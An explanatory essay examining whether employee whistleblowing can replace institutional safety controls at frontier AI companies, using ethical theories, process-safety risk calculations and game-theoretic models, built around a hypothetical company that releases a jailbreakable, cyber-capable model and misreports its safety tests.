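# Can disclosure by employees substitute for institutional safety controls?

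## What counts as insider disclosure, and what counts as an institutional control?

Companies that build dangerous technology learn about its dangers in two ways. They run standing procedures, such as tests, reviews and audits, on a schedule or whenever a set condition arises. Some employees also notice problems while working and decide to tell someone. At frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, the staff who build and test a new model often know its risks before anyone else.

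In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical AI company that trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine internal safety evaluation finds that a user who talks the model out of its refusals (a "jailbreak") can get it to plan and execute cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company wants to keep up with its rivals, so it adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to bypass, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* has a version with biological weapons instead of cyberattacks.

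Suppose one employee knows both what the test found and what the company told the public. Can the company, or society, rely on that person to speak up? Or does the fact that so much depends on one person show that something else should have stopped the release? The company's safety test worked, but the company had nothing in place to stop the release in response to the finding.

### Disclosure and its steps

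Insider disclosure, commonly called whistleblowing, happens when an employee, former employee or contractor passes on information about a danger or wrong that they learned of through their work. An internal report goes to a manager, a dedicated office or the board, while an external disclosure goes to a regulator, legislator, journalist or the public. The definition does not depend on motives, which the legal scholar DeMott, in *Whistleblowers*, finds are often mixed and frequently unknowable. The danger also does not have to involve a crime. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company in their example has broken any law.

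The law protects only some insider disclosures. A disclosure is protected when the law forbids retaliation for it, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or other harm done to someone because they disclosed. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites a California rule that protects reports of illegal acts and a New York rule that protects reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety. According to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, California's newer law on frontier AI, SB 53, also protects some reports of danger, but only those about a "catastrophic risk" that arises from a limited class of model behaviours. Laws also vary in whom they protect. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the federal bill of that name could leave out evaluators whom companies contract to test frontier models. An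 evaluator who reports a dangerous result still makes an insider disclosure, but it may not be protected.

The employee who knows about the test can raise the problem at several levels. The first is usually a manager, who may be able to fix it the same day, or who may be responsible for the release date. The next is a dedicated internal channel, such as a hotline or compliance office, which is outside the chain of command that approved the release but still answers to the company. After that comes the board, whose directors can overrule management if they hear about the problem. DeMott argues that the law should make directors responsible for adopting and overseeing whistleblower policies so that they get involved earlier.

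After the board, the next step is to disclose outside the company, to a regulator. A regulator can demand documents and, where the law gives it the power, order a halt. The last step is disclosure to the public, usually through a journalist, which is the hardest to reverse. US trade-secret law treats these two steps differently. As LawAI explains, a federal statute has since 2016 given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover telling a newspaper. Public disclosure also carries a safety risk, because published details of a dangerous capability may help other people reproduce it.

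People don't always take these steps in order. Tyler Shultz worked in the laboratories of Theranos, which sold blood tests that did not work as it claimed. In DeMott's account, he wrote to the New York health department under a pseudonym, told his grandfather, who sat on the board, and sent the chief executive long written statements of testing discrepancies. The chief operating officer sent a hostile reply, and Shultz resigned. Later he talked at length to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and DeMott thinks publication in that newspaper most likely doomed the company.

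An older case, *Dirks v. SEC*, shows that disclosing to someone with the power to act doesn't ensure that they use it. Former officers of a fraudulent insurance company failed to get state regulators to act, so they took their information to a securities analyst. He discussed what he found with clients, who sold the stock. The state insurance authority impounded the company's records only after the price collapsed.

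### Resigning with a warning

Resigning with a public warning is different from disclosing specific facts. Suppose the employee in the opening case quits and posts that the company no longer takes safety seriously. Readers learn that a knowledgeable person cared enough to give up a job, which is some evidence of a problem. But the post names no model, test or date, so readers can't check the claim and a regulator can't do much with it.

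If the employee instead sends an agency the evaluation report and the company's public statement about it, officials can compare the two, demand the underlying records and ask management to explain the gap. They hardly need to trust the employee. An employee who stays can also see what the company does next, which the one who resigned cannot. A bare expression of alarm counts as insider disclosure only in a weak sense, because most of the value lies in the facts that come with it.

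A non-disclosure agreement covers confidential information, so it mainly deters people from handing over facts. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, so it can suppress even a general warning. Bullock and Arnold recount that in May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to accept both kinds of terms or lose their vested equity. The terms would have barred even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

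### Institutional controls

An institutional safety control is a standing procedure that finds or stops a danger and does not depend on anyone volunteering. It has an owner and a defined trigger. Six kinds matter most for AI companies.

A capability test with a threshold measures whether a model can do something dangerous and specifies the response, such as stronger safeguards or no release, if the model reaches the threshold. Independent review gives the launch decision, or a veto over it, to people outside the product team whose pay and standing do not depend on the launch. Internal audit checks whether staff followed the company's own procedures, and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Incident reporting requires staff to log defined events, including near misses, so that someone can look for patterns and fix causes. In an outside audit, a firm or institute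 with no stake in the product examines the tests and records directly. In a regulatory inspection, officials have the legal power to demand access and impose penalties.

Bullock and Arnold mention safety evaluations, third-party audits and incident reports among the ways a government could learn of AI risks. They add that, as of 2025, the United States had mostly not made such tools mandatory.

People operate all of these controls, so human involvement does not distinguish a disclosure from a control. An evaluator whose job is to file results with a review panel before each release is operating a control. If the same evaluator writes to the board because nobody asked for the results, that is a disclosure. Incident reporting is a borderline case. It is a control if a rule specifies what staff must log and someone checks the logs, but if it depends on goodwill, it is effectively a channel for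 internal reports.

A control can also detect a danger without being able to stop it. Stopping it requires stop authority, which is the recognised power to halt a test, training run or release. The evaluators in the opening case evidently didn't have that power.

### Replacement, complement or backstop

It is easy to run together three claims about how disclosure relates to controls.

The replacement claim is that disclosure can do what controls do, so a company or legislature can manage without controls. The best premise for it is that employees are better informed than outsiders. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers, argues that employees can detect risks significantly better than hypothetical regulators could, because AI develops fast and few outsiders understand the technology or the companies' culture. That seems plausible,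 but the replacement claim doesn't follow from it. In the opening case, employees had detected the danger and the model was released anyway. Disclosure can also replace controls without anyone arguing that it should, if lawmakers protect whistleblowers and require nothing else.

Bullock and Arnold hold the complement claim, that disclosure and controls work side by side and each supplies what the other misses. They expect AI whistleblowers to remain a key source of information however good the government's other ways of gathering it become. They point to securities trading, which is thoroughly regulated, yet the US Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012. These figures are good evidence that disclosure stays useful where controls are strong, but not evidence of how well it would work alone, because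 those whistleblowers could go to an established agency with the staff and legal powers to follow up.

The backstop claim is stricter than the complement claim. A backstop is a safeguard meant to act only when the main controls have failed or been bypassed. If disclosure is a backstop, an external disclosure about a dangerous release is also evidence that a control broke down, and the company also has to find out which one. Under the complement claim, the company only has to deal with the danger.

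Some people who work with whistleblowers would reject the word "backstop". Ben Theron, writing for a whistleblower-support organisation in IRMSA's *Whistleblowing as Risk Control*, calls whistleblowing a "primary risk detection control", one of the few mechanisms that can expose concealed misconduct. He has a point about concealment. If a manager falsifies a test result, every later control that relies on it fails, but a colleague who saw the original can still report the change. Yet Theron also holds that most whistleblowing systems are structurally unsafe, and that rational people who face them stay silent. It is worrying to depend on a primary control that can fail under bad management. He proposes redesigning the system with independent channels, competent investigators and fixed escalation routes, which would make it much more like an institutional control.

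### Four tests for a safeguard

Choosing among these claims requires some way of comparing a person with a procedure. Four questions can be put to either:

1. Does it act without a volunteer?
2. Is it independent of those it checks?
3. Can it stop the activity?
4. Can an outsider verify that it works?

The tests are this reference's own, not an established standard. They resemble the criteria for an "independent protection layer" used by process-safety engineers, who work to prevent accidents such as explosions at chemical plants.

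The engineers' method, layers of protection analysis, takes one accident scenario at a time. The analyst estimates how often the first cause arises and multiplies that by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. Harsono, Waters and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the layers of protection analysis (LOPA) method to high containment level*, adapt the method to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. One line of their sample calculation has a cause that arises once in 100 years and three layers that fail 20%, 10% and 10% of the time:

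0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00002 per year

Multiplying gives an estimate of one accident in 50,000 years, but this is only valid if the layers fail independently. When a single cause can disable several layers together, which is called a common-cause failure, *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, advises taking credit for only one of them. If the last two layers share such a cause, the estimate worsens to one accident in 5,000 years. Witnesses can also fail from a common cause, so it would be a mistake to count ten employees who have all signed the same non-disparagement agreement as ten separate safeguards.

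Harsono and colleagues say a layer must be specific, independent, dependable and auditable to count in the calculation. *Applying a semi-quantitative risk assessment on petroleum production unit* (Eltahan, Toderas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four criteria for crude-oil pumps. The glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists seven attributes, including access security and management of change.

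The volunteer test comes closest to "dependable". For Eltahan and colleagues, a dependable layer reduces risk by a particular percentage. Nobody can put a percentage on a safeguard that relies on someone choosing to come forward, because that choice depends on the person's savings, visa and temperament. Engineers do count people as safeguards, but with conditions. Harsono and colleagues count staff trained to respond to unsafe situations as a procedural layer. In *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004) give credit for an operator's response only if the alarm is independent of the process control system, the operator has enough time, and there is an effective action to take. Even then, they allow at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The employee in the opening case has had the alarm and may have a little time, but has no effective action to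 take.

A disclosure passes the stopping test only if the person making it has stop authority or reaches someone who has it in time. The most similar criterion is "specific", which requires a layer to prevent or mitigate the particular consequence in question. The stopping test is stricter because mitigation alone does not pass it.

Engineers check whether a safety layer is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. In Primatech's example, the initiating event is an operator's mistake, so a safeguard that needs the same operator to act earns no credit. In a company, the initiating event is often a decision, so the test used here emphasizes independence from the people who made it. A product team's grading of its own model fails this test because it relies on the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

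*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes independence from diversity and argues that a barrier's independence depends on the other barriers and the failure scenario. An employee and an automated test are very different safeguards, but they aren't independent if the employee only knows about the danger because of the test. In that case, both fail whenever the test misses it.

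The verification test adds to "auditable" the requirement that an outsider can do the audit, because a company that audits itself can keep the results private. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, analysts typically leave even the weaker requirement of auditability until somebody has to carry out the audit, if anybody ever does. Disclosure is harder to verify. An outsider can send a trial report through a hotline and time the response, but cannot test whether an employee would risk a career to make a real report. The number of real reports doesn't settle the matter either, since a year without any could mean that the company is safe or that its employees are afraid to report.

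## When may or must an employee disclose, and may an institution rely on it?

A company that cannot test whether its employees would speak up might still count on them to do so because it thinks that is their duty. Whether they have that duty is a separate question from whether the company may rely on it, and philosophers have written much more about the duty.

### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George gave the best-known account in his textbook *Business Ethics*. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes it as the field's standard framework. It concerns external disclosure, and in particular going public. On De George's view, an employee may go public when:

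1. The company, through a product or policy, will do serious and considerable harm to its employees or the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior and made the moral concern clear.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has exhausted the company's internal procedures, going as far as the board if necessary and possible.

The employee must go public if, in addition:

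4. The employee has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer of the danger.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

The requirement that employees first complain internally protects the company and the people who work there. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* notes that unjustified whistleblowing can harm an organisation. A manager who hears of a danger early may also be able to fix it quietly. The requirements of evidence and likely success protect the employee. According to Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle*, De George's theory rests on a general duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. Someone who can't swim has no duty to jump into a river after a drowning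 stranger, and De George doesn't ask employees to ruin their careers when disclosure is unlikely to prevent the harm.

De George requires good evidence only for the duty to disclose, so an employee with no documents may publicly accuse the company if the harm is real and internal complaints have failed. That seems too permissive, because even a sincere accusation can hurt innocent people.

### Loyalty and accuracy

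In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), the moral philosopher Sissela Bok argues that whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. In her view, employees who dissent in public set their own judgement against their colleagues', so they have to make sure that their facts are accurate. Because they also owe those colleagues loyalty, they should go outside the institution only if the internal routes have failed, don't fit the problem, or would take too long. They also owe fairness to the people they accuse. Bok thinks the danger should be specific and fairly close, because nobody can assign responsibility for a danger that is only vaguely foreseen.

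An inaccurate disclosure can do serious harm. In 2012, a new employee at a Canadian health ministry wrongly concluded that nearly every research contract she saw involved malfeasance. The ministry fired seven people, and one researcher died by suicide. The government eventually paid the victims millions of dollars.

*Dissolving the Moral Dilemma of Whistleblowing* applies John Rawls's political philosophy and concludes that it is inconsistent with the kind of loyalty needed to create a dilemma for whistleblowers. Critics call this position extreme because it seems to make whistleblowing always permissible, but the article replies that one can reject loyalty and still count the harms. Michael Davis's impression, in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998), is that most whistleblowers start out as loyal employees, perhaps more loyal than most, and come to feel that the organisation betrayed them.

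Whether employees owe their employer loyalty seems to make little practical difference here. Loyalty mainly requires an employee to raise the concern internally first, and someone who cares only about preventing harm has nearly the same reason to do so. The accuracy of the disclosure matters on either view.

### Davis's complicity theory

Davis, who studies the engineering profession, argued in 1996 that De George's theory fits badly with the facts about whistleblowers, and he described three paradoxes.

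He calls one of them the paradox of burden. A duty to prevent harm when doing so takes little personal sacrifice hardly ever applies to whistleblowers, because disclosure usually requires a great deal of it. Nearly everyone the theory was supposed to guide therefore has no duty under it.

Davis's paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers reveal something wrong that isn't about to hurt anyone. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to a presidential commission about the space shuttle *Challenger* after it exploded. Boisjoly's testimony came too late to save the crew, though it could keep the official record from being false. Davis thinks calling a false record a "harm" stretches the word until it means little more than "moral wrong".

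The paradox of failure concerns De George's requirement that employees have good reason to expect success before they have a duty to disclose. Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so employees who know this will seldom have that duty.

Defenders of De George's approach reply that the paradoxes rest on misreadings of the theory and of cases like *Challenger*. Davis also grants them that the theory offers sufficient conditions for a duty and does not claim that those conditions are necessary. But on that reading, De George gives most real whistleblowers no answer, which is not much better than giving them the wrong one.

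Davis's alternative starts from the employee's own part in the wrong. He holds that employees must reveal what they know to the public, or to a suitable agent of the public, when:

1. What they would reveal comes from their work for an organisation.
2. They belong to that organisation voluntarily.
3. They believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
4. They believe that their work will contribute, more or less directly, to the wrong if (but not only if) they do not reveal what they know.
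5. They are justified in believing both of these things.
6. Both beliefs are true.

Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts this approach, which is about how guilt is distributed, with the view that whistleblowing is justified by the harm it prevents. Focusing on guilt instead of harm prevention answers all three paradoxes. Most people think that the duty not to take part in a wrong holds even when it requires a large sacrifice, unlike the duty to help strangers. A serious wrong can involve a lie or an injustice without any further harm. Someone who discloses a wrong stops contributing to it even if nobody listens.

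### The cyberattack example under both theories

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical about the cyber-capable model continues with an employee confidentially reporting the test results to a government agency. Suppose she is the evaluator who ran the test.

The harm is serious enough to count under De George's theory. But he requires that the company *will* do harm through its product, and the test shows only that the model could help someone who wanted to attack. He doesn't say how likely the attack has to be. This is a large gap for AI models, because test results may be the only evidence anyone has before the first attack.

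The evaluator then has to tell her manager and, if that fails, go up through the company to the board. The model has already been released, so someone could misuse it while she does this. Davis's restatement of De George's theory lets her skip the remaining steps if the danger to others makes them unreasonable, which seems right here. She may then disclose. A confidential report to an agency does the company less damage than a newspaper story, so it should, if anything, be easier to justify.

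For De George, whether she must disclose depends on her evidence and her prospects of bringing about change. The evaluation report and the company's public statement, side by side, would convince most people that the company had misreported its results. They are weaker evidence that the new safeguards will fail, unless someone has recorded a successful attempt to get past them. If the agency can't order the company to withdraw the model, she may have no good reason to expect a change. She also has to weigh the personal risk. Bullock and Arnold doubted in 2025 that she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her.

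Davis's theory establishes a duty to disclose much more readily. The evaluator learned of the results through her work, and she joined the company voluntarily. Misleading the public about a dangerous product is a serious wrong even if no attack ever happens. Her work contributes to that wrong because the company's statement is more believable when people know it has evaluators who run such tests. If she justifiably believes all this and it is true, she must tell the agency or the public.

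Davis's conditions don't mention internal procedures, but they give the employee a reason to use them first. If her manager corrects the statement and withdraws the model, her work no longer contributes to a wrong and she has nothing left to disclose. Resigning quietly would not end her contribution, since the company could keep benefiting from the tests she had already run.

#### If she doubts that it will help

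If the evaluator thinks the agency will probably file her report and do nothing, she may still disclose under De George's theory but doesn't have to, whereas under Davis's theory she must disclose anyway.

De George's requirement of success is less clear than it looks, because it combines two standards that can come apart. Take some invented numbers. Say that an attack would cost $50 million, that there is a 20% chance of one if nobody intervenes, and that her report has a 5% chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of reporting is

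0.05 × 0.2 × $50 million = $500,000

That might be roughly what she stands to lose. If the attack would cost $5 billion instead, the expected benefit of reporting is $50 million, and the chance is well worth taking. But reporting still fails 95% of the time, so she has no good reason to believe it will work. When the possible harm is very large, it seems more sensible to ask whether the chance of preventing it is worth what she could lose than whether she is likely to succeed. Revised in this way, De George's theory would require disclosure more often, but still not when the chance of success was negligible.

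Davis's theory has the opposite problem. If disclosure will certainly achieve nothing, it is strange to say that she must give up her career for it. Davis can answer that she would otherwise be helping to deceive people. But she might be able to stop helping with a smaller sacrifice, for example by refusing to let the company cite her work, and it isn't obvious that she would still be complicit.

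#### If she isn't sure of the evidence

Suppose the evaluators disagree about whether the safeguards will hold. De George's evidence condition is probably not met, so the evaluator has no duty to disclose, and if the danger turns out not to be real, she did not have permission either. Davis requires her beliefs to be justified and true, so whether she has a duty can depend on something she cannot check.

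However, the evaluator may be much surer of the wrongdoing than of the danger. She has read the test report and the public statement, and she knows they don't match. That is enough for Davis, even if reasonable people could disagree about the safeguards. Following Bok's advice about accuracy, she can report the mismatch as a fact and her doubts about the safeguards as a judgement, and let the agency investigate.

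Conversely, De George's theory can apply where Davis's does not. A company might publish its results honestly and sincerely believe that its safeguards are adequate, while the evaluator has good evidence that they aren't. De George's conditions can all be met in this case, but Davis's may not be, because an honest mistake about a hard technical question is not clearly serious moral wrongdoing. Davis's theory also gives no duty to an engineer from an unrelated team who comes across the test report on a shared drive, because his work contributes nothing to the release. He knows as much as the evaluator does, and De George's theory treats them alike.

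These gaps matter to a company that hopes to rely on its employees' sense of duty. If employees follow De George, the company won't hear from those who expect disclosure to change nothing. If they follow Davis, it may not hear from bystanders or about honest mistakes. Under either view, a conscientious employee could correctly decide to say nothing.

### Is disclosure a sign that the organisation has failed?

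Davis also looked at whistleblowing from the organisation's side in *Avoiding the Tragedy of Whistleblowing* (1989), which became a chapter of his 1998 book. He defines a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who takes information out of the normal channels to stop what they believe is a moral wrong. This includes going over a manager's head as well as going to the press.

Davis argues that whistleblowing is always proof of organisational trouble, because employees don't go outside normal channels unless those channels seem inadequate. He also considers it proof of management failure, since several managers have usually heard the complaint already and failed to resolve it. He still thinks the warning is better than silence, and compares the whistleblower to someone who knocks on the door of a burning house, which is unwelcome but better than sleeping until the fire reaches the bed.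 San Francisco's rapid transit authority, BART, fired three engineers who had reported trouble with the program for its new driverless trains. The firings didn't fix the technical problem, and after a train ran through a station and off the tracks, BART also had to explain why it had ignored the engineers.

Davis wants an organisation to be able to use bad news before anyone has to go outside the normal reporting channels. Some of his suggestions are simple, such as a space on a form for "risks", which almost forces the person filling it out to name one. Others change managers' incentives. He describes a manager who learns that her predecessor improved profits by skipping maintenance. If the organisation blames whoever is in charge when a problem is reported, she has a strong incentive to keep quiet until she moves on. If it traces responsibility back to whoever caused the problem, she wants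 to hear about it as soon as possible. A new head of safety at an AI company would face the same incentives on discovering that an earlier model was approved on the basis of a bad test.

A disclosure is evidence of organisational trouble, and good evidence if managers had the facts and did nothing, but Davis's phrase "always proof" is too strong. He says himself that some people become whistleblowers because they explained the danger badly or paid too little attention to their audience's feelings. Others are wrong, or lose a fair argument and refuse to accept it. Someone therefore still has to find out what happened.

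The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018) that whistleblowing is praiseworthy but not a duty when it is one individual's act of dissent. It becomes a duty when it is part of an organisation's practices of public accountability. In their view, people who hold a role in an institution have powers under its rules and must answer for how they use them. When someone misuses a role, the others have a duty to call attention to it as an ordinary part of their jobs, and the institution has a duty to make this possible.

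In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), Ceva and Bocchiola distinguish this "deontic" view from the "extrema ratio" view, on which whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of conscience and a last resort. They think the two views are useful together. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, they go further and say that an institution's own members should be primarily responsible for overseeing it.

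Much of the conflict with Davis disappears if we consider internal reports and external disclosures separately. Suppose the evaluator uses a hotline that her company set up for safety concerns. For Ceva and Bocchiola, she is doing her duty and helping the organisation correct itself. For Davis, she isn't a whistleblower, because she used a normal channel. He would be pleased, since alternative channels are among his main ways of making whistleblowing unnecessary. A company that receives many such reports may be functioning well.

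If an employee goes to an outside agency because her managers ignored her, Davis sees this as a sign of organisational trouble. Ceva and Bocchiola can agree with that and still hold that she may well have a duty to report. The duty exists because someone else failed in theirs, so her disclosure can be right and still indicate a problem in the organisation.

The case in between is an employee's email to a board member whom company policy gives her no right to contact. This is an internal report, since nothing has left the company, but Davis would count it as whistleblowing and as a sign of trouble. He seems to be right, since the rules need to change if the board learns of a dangerous release only because an employee broke them.

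One remaining disagreement is whether whistleblowing should be a common way of holding officials accountable. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, which responds to a related account of corruption by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, argues that it should remain a last resort. This is persuasive for external disclosures, because even accurate ones do damage. It is much less persuasive for internal reports, which do little damage and can be routine.

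The claim that oversight should rest primarily with an institution's own members is harder to accept for a company that builds dangerous technology. In the cyberattack example, the evaluator could demand an explanation from her managers, but she couldn't make them delay the release until they gave one. Mutual accountability does little good unless someone can also stop the people who have to answer. Ceva and Bocchiola's argument is about public accountability, which is easier to apply to a government office than to a private company. However, a company whose product could disable critical infrastructure also has a fair amount of power over the public.

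A company may rely on internal reports if it makes reporting part of employees' jobs, gives someone responsibility for acting on the reports, and protects those who make them. It can't reasonably rely on external disclosure in the same way, because that would mean planning to ignore its own staff.

### Who pays for disclosure?

Another objection is that relying on employees to disclose is unfair. Suppose twenty employees know about the dangerous release, and the company has no independent review panel, which would have prevented it. One employee reports it to the agency, the agency acts, and the public is safer. The employee with the strongest conscience has borne the whole burden of protecting the public, while the other nineteen have kept their jobs and friends and the company has saved the price of the panel.

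Employees who disclose can suffer serious harm. Estimates of how often employers retaliate vary widely, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) gives demotion, bullying, dismissal and even imprisonment as reasons to hesitate before calling whistleblowing obligatory. Davis describes subtler damage that a law can't easily prevent. Former friends avoid the whistleblower. Managers come to associate the whistleblower's name with unpleasantness, which affects their decisions about pay and promotion. Other employers don't want someone who has caused trouble elsewhere, so the whistleblower's best hope of a continued career may be with the old employer.

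Relying on employees' consciences in this way also tends to make future disclosure less likely. If the employee who spoke out leaves or loses all influence, the company has one fewer person who would do it next time, and the nineteen who remain may be deterred by what they saw happen.

Well-paid professionals arguably accept a duty to disclose dangers when they take the job. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States puts the health, safety and welfare of the public ahead of duties to an employer. Engineers choose their profession, and they receive money and status partly because others trust their judgement. A safety evaluator at a frontier AI company is in a similar position. The company hired her to find dangers, and she is probably paid more than most of the people who would suffer from a cyberattack, so it isn't unfair to expect more courage from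 her than from a cleaner who happens to see the test report.

This reply works for some employees but not for everyone who might see a danger. Contractors may have neither the salary nor the security. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* points out that people in a hierarchy have different degrees of power to counteract unjust practices, and therefore different degrees of responsibility. The executives who approved the misleading statement could have corrected it in an afternoon at little risk. It would be perverse for the heaviest burden to fall on a junior evaluator because those executives chose not to act.

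High pay is also a weaker answer than it appears if much of it is equity that the company can take back. Extra pay compensates someone for a risk only if they keep the money if the risk materialises. Shares that an employee would lose by disclosing give her a reason not to disclose.

Even employees who have accepted a duty to report have not accepted every hardship that their employer could have spared them. Firefighters agree to enter burning buildings, but this doesn't entitle the fire department to save money on breathing equipment. An AI company that wanted to rely on its employees' consent would have to tell recruits that it has no independent review of releases and that it expects them to sacrifice their careers if a release is dangerous, and few companies seem likely to do so.

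If reporting is an organisational duty, as Ceva and Bocchiola believe, the organisation should bear the burden. It can do this for internal reports by giving employees time to investigate and protecting their pay and prospects afterwards. Its promises are much less reliable for external disclosures, because the employee has just exposed the managers who would have to keep them. Someone outside the organisation has to provide that protection, which is one reason Bullock and Arnold want a federal law.

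## How likely is a danger seen inside to be reported and stopped?

An employee who accepts a duty to disclose may still not stop anything. Before a disclosure can prevent harm, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices a sign of the danger.
2. That person understands what the sign means.
3. They tell someone.
4. The recipient believes them.
5. The recipient acts in time.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

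P(success) = P(notice) × P(understand, if noticed) × P(speak, if understood) × P(believe, if told) × P(act in time, if believed)

A warning gets through only if every step works, so each extra step makes success less likely. If five independent steps each work 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. Layers of protection analysis also multiplies probabilities, but there each extra layer makes the plant safer, because an accident happens only if every layer fails.

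### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that twenty employees of the company with the cyber-capable model have seen the test results and understand them, so the chain starts at the third step. Each of them speaks with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

This is why people expect somebody in a large company to talk, even if most employees never would.

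Now suppose that half the time some shared pressure silences all twenty employees, such as an exit contract they have all signed or a chief executive who has staked the company's survival on the release. The chance that anyone speaks falls to 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44. Some of this drop occurs because each employee now speaks only 5% of the time on average. But twenty independent witnesses who each spoke 5% of the time would still produce a disclosure with probability 0.64. The rest of the drop occurs because the employees are all silent on the same occasions, so even a thousand witnesses would not raise the chance above 0.5.

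If the recipient believes the speaker half the time, and then acts in time half the time, the chance of stopping the release is

0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.11

Doubling the number of witnesses to forty would raise the chance that the danger is reported and stopped only from 0.11 to 0.12. Either removing the pressure the witnesses share or getting the recipient to believe every true report would double it to 0.22.

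The example simplifies by treating the chance that a report is believed as fixed. Two people who come forward separately are more convincing than one, and without the shared pressure, at least two of the twenty speak up about 61% of the time.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The example also assumes that an employee is just as likely to speak with nineteen other witnesses as with none. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which that is false. Each of n witnesses decides, without consulting the others, whether to speak. If at least one speaks, everyone gets a benefit b; otherwise nobody gets anything. Each person who speaks loses an amount c, which is smaller than b. A witness would therefore rather speak than let the danger go ahead, but would prefer that a colleague speak instead.

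Suppose everyone stays silent with the same probability q. A witness who speaks gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b unless the other n − 1 witnesses are all silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Witnesses will be willing to leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

so q^(n−1) = c/b, and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n stay silent is q^n, or

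(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Witnesses | Chance that each speaks (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that nobody speaks (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that nobody speaks (c/b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

A single witness would always speak, because the benefit of disclosure, b, is larger than the burden on the person who speaks, c. Each extra witness adds someone who could speak but makes the others more inclined to leave it to someone else. The second effect is larger, so total silence becomes more likely. However large the group gets, the chance of total silence never exceeds c/b, so lowering c does much more good than adding witnesses. Silence can occur without threats or any other shared pressure, because each witness is counting on the others to speak.

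Experiments support only half of this theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which contradicts it. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reviews several other experiments with similar results, including one in which groups of more than nine people always had a volunteer. She attributes this to people who choose whatever makes the worst possible outcome least bad. They always volunteer, and a large enough group will contain at least one of them.

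This is little reassurance about companies, because in the laboratory volunteering always works and the loss is small and known in advance. At worst, someone who speaks up at a company could lose their career and still see the release go ahead, so Guha's cautious people might well keep quiet.

The model's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that one volunteer is enough. Suppose, as in the worked example, that a disclosure leads to timely action only a quarter of the time. The expected benefit of speaking is then at most b/4. If the cost is b/2, speaking isn't worth it even for someone who is sure that nobody else will, so in the model nobody speaks. Doubt that managers will listen can therefore keep employees from reporting a danger at all.

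The game also leaves out several features of real workplaces. The benefit b is what the witness personally cares about, which may be far less than the public's gain and, for many employees, less than the cost. Witnesses often don't know how many others have seen the same thing. They can also talk to one another, and *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a cost that falls as more people volunteer. A larger group can then be more likely to act, if the cost is low enough. This may apply to colleagues who sign a letter together, since twenty people are harder to dismiss than one.

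### Noticing and understanding

Employees are well placed to notice trouble. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) point out that employees pick up relevant information through their ordinary work, whereas an outside investigator has to look for it. They argue that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing.

But people can see a warning sign without recognising what it means. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 84% of the perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, yet the typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The investigators recorded those signs when they already knew who was guilty, which makes the signs look more obvious than they were. Most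 perpetrators also tried to hide the fraud, and only 11% of the cases involved no concealment.

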